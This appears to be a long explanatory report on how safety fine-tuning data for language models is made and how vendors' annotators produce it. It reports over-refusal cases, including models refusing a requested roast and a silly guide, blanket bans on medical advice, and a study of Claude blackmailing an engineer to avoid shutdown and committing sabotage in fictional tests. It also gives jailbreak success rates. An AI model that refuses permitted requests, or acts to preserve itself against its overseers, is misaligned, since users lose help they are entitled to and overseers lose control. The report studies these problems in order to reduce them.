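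By the same calculation, A and C have a similarity of only 0.17, so the filter would keep both. An embedding model trained on meaning should bring A and C closer, but it would not necessarily push A and B apart, because both are about getting into a flat without a key. The problem is worse for long prompts, where one changed word is a smaller part of the whole.

Neuwinger and colleagues deliberately created pairs like A and B by filling the same template with harmful and harmless words. A filter that ignored labels when comparing prompts could remove many of these pairs. Comparing only prompts with the same label keeps them, provided the labels are right. Labels on such close pairs may be wrong, since native or fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones.

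### Looking for gaps inside the model

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, examines what the prompts activate inside the model being trained, rather than describing the prompts themselves with categories or embeddings. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, and a language model can describe them by reading the texts that activate them.

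The developers used about 65,000 features from one layer of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

1. Run a sample of WildJailbreak prompts through the model and record which features become active.
2. Have a judge model read each feature's description and score its relevance to safety training.
3. Give priority to relevant features that no prompt in the sample activated.
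4. Have a language model write a plain prompt for each target feature, several adversarial versions of it, and a refusal or a helpful answer as appropriate.
5. Keep an example only if its prompt activates the target feature.

The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of randomly generated safety examples left substantial gaps in coverage, as did examples sampled from WildJailbreak. But the figure is high in large part because the last step discards every prompt that fails to activate its target feature. A feature counts as covered if even one prompt activates it, so the figure measures variety but not how evenly the prompts are spread across features.

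A more useful test is whether the data makes the model safer. The developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus various safety datasets, then tested it on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Accuracy in the table averages the share of harmful prompts handled safely and the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Safety data added | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
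| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 aimed at features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 safety examples, the new method came within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved with 120,000. Its whole gain over the other two sets of 8,000 came from fewer false refusals, since attacks succeeded slightly more often. A larger number of harmless prompts probably doesn't explain the gain, because the mixes were balanced between harmful and harmless examples. The result is surprising for a method meant to teach a model to refuse rare harms, but the test may contain few of those harms because its prompts come from the same dataset in which the developers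 looked for gaps.

Some of the difference may be chance, since the false refusal rate rose from 34.5% with 8,000 WildJailbreak examples to 43.0% with 40,000, then fell to 21.5% with 120,000.

The method could still find harms missing from existing taxonomies, as long as the model already represents them and the judge classifies them as relevant. A developer would have to repeat the analysis for each new model because the features are specific to each model.

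### Varied sources of answers

A dataset with diverse prompts can still have very similar answers, and measuring only the prompts doesn't reveal this. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that many answers in public safety datasets follow the same template, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't".

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of drawing the answers in a fine-tuning dataset from different sources. They used Dolly-15k, a collection of about 15,000 general questions and tasks with human-written answers. They kept the prompts and had language models write new answers, using either one Llama 3.1 model for the whole set or four models from different developers. They repeated this with small, medium and large models, then fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the resulting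 datasets.

The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning data, not safety data, and measured how much it weakened the models' existing safety training. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to 1,120 prompts that combined harmful requests with jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers from 1 to 5, and those rated 4 or 5 counted as seriously harmful.

| Fine-tuning answers written by | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
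| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 38.03% | 14.06% |
| People | 54.47% | 48.39% |
| One small model | 66.28% | 64.10% |
| Four small models | 59.44% | 39.55% |
| One medium model | – | 21.89% |
| Four medium models | – | 28.75% |
| One large model | – | 30.12% |
| Four large models | – | 50.81% |

Every fine-tuning set made the models more vulnerable. Using several source models reduced the damage when the sources were small, but increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several large models may give conflicting signals about safety, though they didn't test this explanation.

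The human answers were the most diverse by both self-BLEU and average cosine distance, but training on them did by far the most damage to safety on harmful requests without jailbreaks. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of seriously harmful answers from 1.25% to 47.22%, compared with 3.86% after training on answers from one small model and 2.05% with four. The human answers were also much shorter, averaging about 79 tokens against 243 for the models' answers, which may partly explain both their low repetition and their effect on the model.

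The comparison between one source and four has a similar problem. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that adding sources also mixes styles and kinds of safety training. The single source was always a Llama model, so its answers would have been closer to the usual output of the Llama models trained on them. A cleaner test would use several sources with similar styles and safety behaviour, and would include single sources from outside the Llama family.

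## Where the target responses come from

Every prompt in an SFT dataset needs a target response. Annotators can write it themselves or correct a model's draft, or a model can write it following the developer's instructions.

Suppose a dataset needs 10,000 responses. Writing them by hand at ten minutes each takes one person about ten months of full-time work. Correcting drafts at three minutes each takes about three months. A model can produce all of them within hours, though somebody still has to write its instructions and check samples of its output.

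| Method | Cost | Consistency | Typical faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People write the answer | High | Varies between writers | Short answers, lecturing, misreadings of the safety policy |
| People edit a model's draft | Medium | Fairly high, because editors keep most of the draft | Errors that a fluent draft hides from the editor |
| A model writes under instructions | Low | High, in wording as well as in decisions | Stock phrases, vague warnings, one mistake repeated many times |

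When a model writes the responses, a mistake in its instructions can spoil every answer in a harm category, whereas an annotator who misreads the policy spoils only their own answers.

### Llama 2 and the handwritten answer

Meta began fine-tuning Llama 2 on public instruction data, but Touvron and colleagues found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality. They set aside millions of those examples and instead used a much smaller set from annotators recruited by vendors, which notably improved the results. They stopped after collecting 27,540 examples, which covered both ordinary and safety prompts.

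Meta's researchers then compared handwritten answers with the fine-tuned model's own on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. This suggests that paying people to write many more answers would have helped little. It doesn't show that Meta could have done without handwritten answers, because the sample was small and the model had itself learned from answers people wrote.

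Meta moved most of its annotation effort to preference data and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. For safety, it switched after only a few thousand handwritten demonstrations, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

Handwritten answers can also teach over-refusal. In a safety example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks the model to roast them brutally, with swearing. The annotator declines, explains that hurting someone's feelings on purpose is never acceptable, and offers constructive feedback instead. The user had asked for the insults, so a model that imitates this answer will probably refuse a fairly harmless kind of joke.

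### Writing answers with the policy in view

A model needs to know the developer's rules before it can write answers that follow them. The usual method is context distillation, which shows the rules to the model that writes the answers and hides them from the model that learns:

1. Take a prompt $x$ and look up $c$, the part of the safety policy that covers its harm category.
2. Place $c$ before $x$ and have a teacher model write an answer $y$.
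3. Check $y$ against the policy, and discard or rewrite it if it fails.
4. Delete $c$ and store only $x$ and $y$.
5. Fine-tune the student model on the stored pairs.

The teacher samples an answer $y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)$ given the rules $c$ and the prompt $x$. The student trains on $x$ and $y$ with the ordinary SFT loss, without seeing $c$, so it has to learn to give the teacher's answer from the prompt alone. Afterwards the developer doesn't have to include a long policy in every conversation, and a user who downloads the model can't simply leave the policy out. K2's GPT-written answers came from a version of this method.

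The model that writes the target responses can be the same one that is trained on them. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts, then removed it and trained the model on the original prompts paired with its own safer answers. Instructions tailored to the harm category raised the safety scores further. For misinformation, the instruction was to correct the false claim, add evidence and point to other sources.

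Using the method on harmless prompts led to more false refusals, so the team restricted it to adversarial ones. Even there, it could replace a good answer with generic warnings, so the team kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. This prevents some of the damage, but a safety reward model may still score a needless refusal higher. In one published example, a user asks for a "silly guide" to convince someone that the moon landing was faked, and Llama 2 declines under both the general and the tailored instructions.

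A model can write most of the rules itself. In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) gave the model they were training a short handwritten constraint and had it expand this into a full set of rules. The model then answered harmful requests under those rules, reasoning first so that it wouldn't give every request the same refusal. The researchers removed the rules and the reasoning before training, and needed fewer than 50 human annotations. However, a model that writes its own rules can leave some out.

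### Training on the reasoning as well

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described a way to include that reasoning in the training data for its o-series models.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It puts the policy for the prompt's harm category in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$. A judge model that is given the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy and trains the model to produce $z$ and $y$ from the prompt alone. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, with rewards from the same judge.

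Because the chain of thought discusses the relevant rules, the student learns the policy's contents as well as how to answer. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, in which a model uses written principles to produce training labels but the trained model is never given the principles.

People still write the policy, but not the answers or reasoning. Using one judge for both stages saves work, but any type of error it tends to miss affects the SFT data and then the rewards.

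OpenAI reports that the resulting o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on model-written answers evidently doesn't always make a model over-refuse. But the comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT data.

OpenAI didn't release its policies or its dataset. *STAR-1* (2025) supplies an open version. Its developers wrote policies for eight harm categories, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding. The developers matched prompts to categories and gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each prompt with its category and policy.

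### Four ways to answer

Deliberative alignment originally had the model decide whether to comply or refuse, but many requests have better answers in between. For example, the question "What are the most effective methods car thieves use?" could come from a thief, a novelist or a worried owner. The answers in the table are invented, and the scores follow OpenAI's 1-to-4 scale for grading the helpfulness of safe answers.

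| Kind of answer | Example | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 1 |
| Refusal with help | I won't go into how thieves steal cars, but I can help you choose a lock or an alarm for yours. | 2 or 3 |
| Partial safe answer | Thieves often take cars with the keys left inside, copy the signal from a keyless fob, or tow the car away. A steering lock and a signal-blocking pouch for the fob both help. | 3 |
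| Full answer | The same methods, with the equipment, the easiest models to steal and each step in order. | Not scored, because it is unsafe |

OpenAI's newer policy calls for the partial answer here. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of car theft but not usable instructions. If the user adds that they want to steal a neighbour's car, the model should politely refuse to give even the overview.

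The older approach made the model too sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a request for the exact electrical settings needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material remotely. It refused the more suspicious-sounding version and fully answered the other. GPT-5, trained with the newer approach, withheld the settings when it received the version that o3 had answered. It instead referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

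To build the SFT data, OpenAI changed the teacher's instructions. They now allow a direct answer, a partial safe answer (which OpenAI calls a "safe completion") or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives, but not a flat refusal.

Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers. With invented scores, a flat refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and a full but dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ earns nothing. A partial answer with $h = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.7. Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe safety violation.

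Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On openly malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

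The human ratings are stronger evidence. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The approach also made failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the matched experiment. Even the matched models differed in both SFT and reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the main change.

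*ALTSTEER* (2026) also moves away from bare refusals. The model still refuses, but the method adjusts its internal activity while it writes so that the refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Answers based on a constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that explains the values it wants them to have. Claude uses the constitution to make training data, including conversations where the constitution might apply, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses.

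Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one of these datasets in detail. They wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions of its own, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. The dataset instead contains conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude did nearly all the writing:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
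2. Invent a difficult situation for each section.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and improve it.
5. Write an answer under temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to follow it more closely.

In one published conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because people who know the grid need to make that decision, but it gives detailed advice on how to choose one.

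Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on this dataset and on several others, then measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- |
| No additional training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answered under extra instructions | About 3% |
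| Advice conversations, all six steps | About 1% |
| Advice conversations without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice conversations without step 6 | 19% |

Filtering alone helped only a little, even though Claude behaved well in every remaining example. The extra instructions produced answers that explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and those answers worked much better. So checking whether a target response makes the right decision may not be enough.

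The last row is puzzling because Claude had already written those answers under instructions to follow the constitution, yet training on them had almost no effect until Claude rewrote them. In the other dataset, instructions alone brought the rate down to 3%. The rewriting clearly mattered for the advice conversations, but the experiment doesn't show what it changed. The tests also concern Claude's own actions, so the percentages don't apply to harmful requests from users.

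Anthropic's method also uses documents with no prompt or answer. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about the constitution or about well-behaved AI systems. Training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

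How well a target response works may also depend on what the model learned earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. For SFT they used 300,000 prompts, a tenth of them about safety, and had a model write answers with the same voice and values as the reflections. When the SFT answers didn't match the reflections, the benefits of the pretraining shrank.

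### Safety Mid-Training

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and SFT in which a model continues to learn from text, usually text that is more carefully chosen. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this stage to teach safety with data that the base model had mostly written itself.

The process started with about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them safe. For each one, the base model wrote a short document with seven headings, including the goal of a good answer, the relevant facts and the possible consequences. It then wrote a chain of thought and an answer based on that document. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked everything and kept the best candidate that scored at least 4 out of 5. If none passed, the base model tried again with Qwen3-32B's feedback, for up to three rounds.

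The resulting dataset had about 200 million tokens. Unlike ordinary SFT, training computed the loss on every token, including prompt tokens.

The base model received each prompt's safety label, background facts, an analysis of the consequences and a reference answer, so its task was closer to explaining a known answer in its own words than to working out a safe one.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven tests. Each SFT run used about 10,000 examples.

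| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30.4% | 34.1% | 25.4% |
| Mid-training | 8.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| SFT, half safety examples | 17.2% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Mid-training, then the same SFT | 8.9% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, no safety examples | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Mid-training, then the same SFT | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The mid-trained models stayed fairly safe even when later training contained no safety data. They had seen many more safety examples in total, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage. When Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning data for SFT of the 4-billion-parameter model, 22.8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 7.5% when they used it for mid-training.

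The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on ordinary tasks also rose, from 47.6% to 73.1%, though some of that gain probably came from learning to answer questions in the expected format. SFT alone raised the score to 65.6%.

The proportion of harmful prompts also mattered. When all the prompts were harmful, no attacks succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply. The best balance came when about a quarter of the prompts were harmful. The experiments only covered models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works for the largest models.

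### Inherited errors

A student model that imitates a teacher's answers can also learn the teacher's mistakes, and teachers do make mistakes on safety data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) counted the harmful answers that several reasoning models gave to the training prompts, and found that larger models gave fewer. Because of this risk, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the responses instead of Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

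A judge can remove harmful answers before training, but using a safer model to write the answers still doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be safer. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their base models without mid-training, using reasoning and answers from either the model itself or the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table again shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

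| Model | SFT prompts | Model's own answers | Claude's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety only | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Safety only | 9.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety only | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General only | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | General only | 13.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General only | 11.6% | 20.4% |

Claude's answers worked better for two of the three models on safety prompts, and worse for all three on other prompts. Copied errors probably don't explain the 26.8%, because the researchers kept only answers that matched the reference answer and the safety label. A small model may learn less from reasoning that is very unlike its own. Some unsafe behaviour can also survive fine-tuning, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces it to the base model.

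A model that writes its own data can still make errors, though. Zhao and colleagues print a document that a base model wrote about the question "How do I give someone bruises?" The model described the question as an attempt to get round a refusal by implying a fictional setting, although the question mentions no such setting. The instructions called for a clear refusal as the goal of a good answer, but the model wrote that the goal was to provide information that makes hurting someone easier.

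Inherited over-refusal is harder to detect because a needless refusal passes most safety checks. The K2-V2 developers took most of their answers from GPT-OSS-120B, and their model then refused most of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The teacher may have been too cautious, or the lack of borderline prompts may have been enough to cause this. Before the teacher writes any training data, a developer can easily test for the first possibility by giving it a few hundred borderline prompts, with the same instructions it will get for the dataset, and counting the refusals.

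## Outsourced annotation teams

A developer that wants people to write prompts or answers usually hires a vendor to find, train and pay them. Two of the largest vendors are the American companies Scale AI and Surge AI. Scale deals with its workers through a separate website called Outlier, and Surge uses one called DataAnnotation.Tech. Nieman Lab lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Outlier's customers. Surge works for Google and OpenAI, among others, and had revenue of $1 billion in 2024, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025).

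Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that the privacy group noyb puts the number of Outlier freelancers at more than 900,000, far more than the 54 people on K2's team. Most of the freelancers' work is unrelated to safety, such as writing and correcting code, solving physics problems and ranking chatbot answers. Scale AI describes work on harmful prompts as a relatively small part of what they do.

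### From developer to annotator

Suppose a developer orders 5,000 pairs of prompts about fraud from a vendor, each pair a harmful prompt and a harmless lookalike. It sends the vendor a deadline and its policy on fraud. The vendor turns the policy into a manual with examples, divides the order into tasks and sets the pay. Annotators take tasks from an online queue. Reviewers, often experienced annotators, accept each pair, correct it or send it back. A project lead answers questions and changes the manual when the same question keeps coming up. The vendor then delivers the accepted pairs, and the developer checks a sample.

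Nobody in this chain sees all of it. Arrangements vary, but knowledge is typically divided like this:

| Level | Usually knows | May not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | How it will use the data | What instructions the annotators received |
| Vendor | The client and the order | What else is in the training data |
| Project lead | The manual and the client's feedback | Why the client drew a line where it did |
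| Reviewer | The manual and many people's submissions | Whether the data improved the model |
| Annotator | The manual and their own tasks | Who the client is, and whether the data is for training or testing |

Annotators' understanding of their task can affect the data. Those who think they are testing a model will look for prompts that break it, but training data also needs plain requests that the model already handles.

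Developers may not know what instructions a vendor gives its annotators. Business Insider's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* describes a Surge spreadsheet that allowed workers to use sources such as Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* but not *The New York Times* or Reddit. Anthropic said Surge had made the list without Anthropic's knowledge or involvement. The list covered sources rather than harm, but a vendor could fill a gap in a safety policy in the same way, and the developer would find out only by reading the vendor's instructions or noticing a pattern in the data.

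Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so a rival developer that orders safety data from Scale reveals some of its policy to a company that Meta partly owns.

### Recruitment, tests and task queues

The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* describes Outlier recruiting experts in medicine, physics and economics. Nieman Lab found that Outlier's workers included reporters with more than ten years' experience, who had never heard of the platform or this kind of work a year earlier.

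New workers have to prove who they are. Under Scale's privacy policy, the company and its contractors can collect workers' selfies, images of identity documents, and audio or video recordings, both at signup and periodically afterwards. The stated purpose is to verify identity and skills, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

A worker may have to complete training and pass tests for each project. A lawsuit against Surge alleges that contractors did a lot of this unpaid before they could start. Dzieza writes in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that the problem was systemic in the industry two years earlier.

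Once accepted, annotators depend on tasks being available. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America study of data workers in the United States, draws on a survey of 160 people and 15 interviews. About two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

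In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Many projects also set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such estimates felt the times were often too short for accurate work. A labour union produced the study with an advocacy group, and it covers data work of every kind, so the percentages may not hold for safety projects. But time pressure would be a particular problem there, because an annotator can refuse a request in ten seconds, while a partial safe answer about car theft takes thought and perhaps some research.

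### Scale's "Air Galoshes" manual

In April 2025, Business Insider reported on a leaked Scale manual for an Outlier project called "Air Galoshes Safety SFT". Annotators on the project wrote harmful prompts and benign twins across dozens of categories. A benign twin is a borderline prompt written to match a particular harmful one. An invented pair might be:

- **Harmful:** Write a text that looks as if it came from my grandmother's bank, asking for her PIN.
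- **Benign twin:** Write a text telling my grandmother that her bank will never ask for her PIN.

The two prompts share a topic, a victim and most of their alarming words. If the same person writes both, the prompts probably also share a style. A shared style matters because a model can learn to rely on any difference between harmful and harmless training prompts. If a language model wrote all the harmful prompts and people wrote all the harmless ones, the trained model might partly learn to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text.

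Annotators had to use the manual's categories, not their own judgement, to decide what was harmful. If the manual listed piracy, an annotator who saw nothing wrong with copying a friend's textbook would still have to write that request as a harmful prompt. An annotator who found questions about poisons sinister would still have to write a matching benign prompt about keeping poisons away from a dog.

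Apart from one absolute prohibition, annotators could expect to write about almost anything the categories covered, including subjects most people would find unpleasant to think about all day.

Scale did not intend its training documents to be public. According to Inc., Scale began restricting access to them in 2025, after Business Insider reported that anyone could open them.

### Surge's safety guidelines

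Surge made a similar mistake. In July 2025, Inc. found an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" in a publicly accessible Google Doc. Contract workers used it when training chatbots on sensitive subjects, and Surge took it down after Inc. contacted the company. The table shows some of what the guidance allowed and prohibited.

| Subject | Not allowed | Allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary | Answering "how do I break into an office building?" | Explaining in general terms how people break into office buildings |
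| Weapons | Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how types of gun compare |
| Gay people | An essay claiming that they all push an agenda | A joke about them that isn't insulting |
| Medicine | Any medical advice | A disclaimer that refers the user to a professional |

The burglary rule depends on a small change of wording. A burglar can ask the permitted question, but will learn only that burglars avoid security and look for unsecured entrances, so the rule prevents harm mainly by limiting detail. This is close to the approach OpenAI later adopted for GPT-5, except that Surge's rule still refuses the "how do I" version outright. A caretaker locked out of the office would get no help, although it would be safe to tell anyone who asked to call a locksmith.

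The guidelines explain their advice on jokes by noting that the user may want inoffensive humour, such as a pun about straight and gay French fries. This explanation is more useful to an annotator than a rule without a reason, because it also applies to requests for jokes about other groups.

Surge's guidelines treated personal judgement differently from Scale's manual. Surge told annotators that most of its changes allowed chatbots to do more than before, and that if they kept marking things as unsafe that they personally considered fine, they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". Annotators could therefore treat their own view as a warning sign when it was more permissive than their reading of the rules, but Surge did not give the same weight in this passage to an annotator's view that the rules were too lax.

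Annotators were told to mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas Le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in digital labour, told Inc. that this omission showed a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. Inc. similarly takes the rule to mean that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern, which seems too strong. The rule only determines whether such a claim counts as dangerous content, and a prediction about AI doesn't help anyone cause harm, whether or not it is correct.

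Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. However, it was last updated on 16 July 2024, only a year earlier, and Inc. describes it as guidance for contract workers. It is also unclear whose policy it was. Surge's clients have included Google and OpenAI, and Futurism notes that its contractors have also worked on Anthropic's Claude, but neither outlet connects the guidelines to a particular client.

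### Why vendors write rules

Without rules, each annotator would apply their own safety policy. If half of them consider a question about lock-picking harmless and half don't, the model is trained on both helpful answers and refusals to nearly identical prompts, and what it learns depends on which annotator got which task. The developer also bases its policy on factors that annotators can't guess, such as the law where it operates or the age of its users.

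Rules also make the work easier to manage. A reviewer can check an answer against a written rule much more easily than against another person's sense of right and wrong. A vendor can train a thousand people from one manual and, when the client changes its policy, revise the manual without hiring people with different opinions.

Le Bonniec argues that annotation is skilled work because annotators have to decide whether a prompt comes from curiosity or dangerous intentions.

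When a written rule is wrong, all the annotators who follow it make the same mistake. Surge's guidelines, for example, never allow medical advice. If a user asks how long to hold a minor burn under cold water, every annotator who follows the rule has to refer the user to a healthcare professional, even though the answer is in any first-aid leaflet. Reviewers will find no errors, because each answer matches the manual, and the model will learn to refuse a question that it could have answered safely. If annotators had used their own judgement, some would have given the first-aid advice, and the project lead might have noticed the problem when their answers differed.

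When no rule covers a case, annotators tend to apply the nearest one. Surge's ban on instructions for a 3D-printed gun, for example, doesn't settle whether to help a student print a plastic prop for a school play. A cautious annotator would refuse, since a reviewer is more likely to reject an answer that seems to break a rule than one that seems too strict. Futurism objects that the ban on encouraging anything "illegal" is vague because laws differ between countries.

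Longer manuals leave fewer gaps but take longer to learn. Reading 83 pages at two minutes a page takes about two and three-quarter hours, and an annotator then has to remember which page applies. If the training is unpaid, annotators have good reason to skim.

A sensible compromise is to have annotators follow the rule but flag it when they think it gives the wrong result. The examples stay consistent while the project lead decides what to do about the rule, and the lead learns about bad rules from the people who apply them most often. This only works if annotators don't lose time or pay by flagging.

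### What annotators earn

The best-known report on pay for safety work is almost four years old. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in *TIME*, reported what OpenAI's outsourced workers earned for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. Most later figures are for data work in general. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025), an AFP story, covers workers in several countries and specialists at Outlier. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), a 404 Media report, covers Kenya.

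| Workers | Kind of work | Reported pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's outsourced workers in Kenya, 2023 | Safety | Less than $2 an hour |
| US data workers in the union's survey | General | Median of $15 an hour |
| A Venezuelan worker in Colombia, 2025 | General | 5 to 25 US cents a task |
| Remotasks, another Scale platform, 2025 | General | About 1 US cent for tasks that can take hours |
| Outlier specialists, 2025 | Biology, coding in Spanish, Malay | $30 to $50 an hour |
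| Kenyan data labellers, 2026 | General | Often a few dollars a day |

As chatbots improve, developers need people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages, which is why Outlier pays higher rates. But specialists haven't replaced cheaper workers, and Scale has used both at once through two platforms. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told AFP that most data labellers live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education.

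None of the recent figures cover safety work specifically, so it is hard to tell how much of that work has moved to specialists. Some tasks clearly need specialists, such as judging answers about poison gas. Writing fifty requests for scam emails doesn't require a degree, though it does take imagination and a good grasp of the manual.

Advertised rates can also overstate earnings because time spent waiting for tasks may be unpaid. The union's study reports a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at $15 an hour. Someone who also spends three unpaid hours waiting earns about $13.60 for each hour at the computer, or about $11.75 with eight hours of waiting.

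Time limits can reduce earnings further. In a lawsuit reported in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), former Outlier worker Steve McKinney alleged that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or denied pay when a project ran over its time limit. For example, suppose Scale pays $30 an hour for a task with a 20-minute limit, and nothing for time beyond it. An annotator who needs 30 minutes to do the task well earns $10 for it, or $20 an hour. If they also spent three unpaid hours in training before doing 24 such tasks, they earn $240 for 15 hours, or $16 an hour.

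When annotators earn no more for a careful new idea, they have a reason to write prompts that closely follow the examples in the manual. Some may also be tempted to have a chatbot write them. A developer that pays for human prompts because it wants variety should therefore check how the vendor pays its annotators.

### Exposure to harmful material

People who write safety data have to think up harmful requests, and sometimes keep a harmful conversation going. In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, workers allege that they had hours-long conversations about suicide, child sexual assault, violence and other disturbing scenarios with a chatbot that kept asking follow-up questions. They say they developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety, and that they didn't get enough warning or support. In court documents seen by AFP from cases against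 Scale, plaintiffs described having to discuss how to poison or murder someone.

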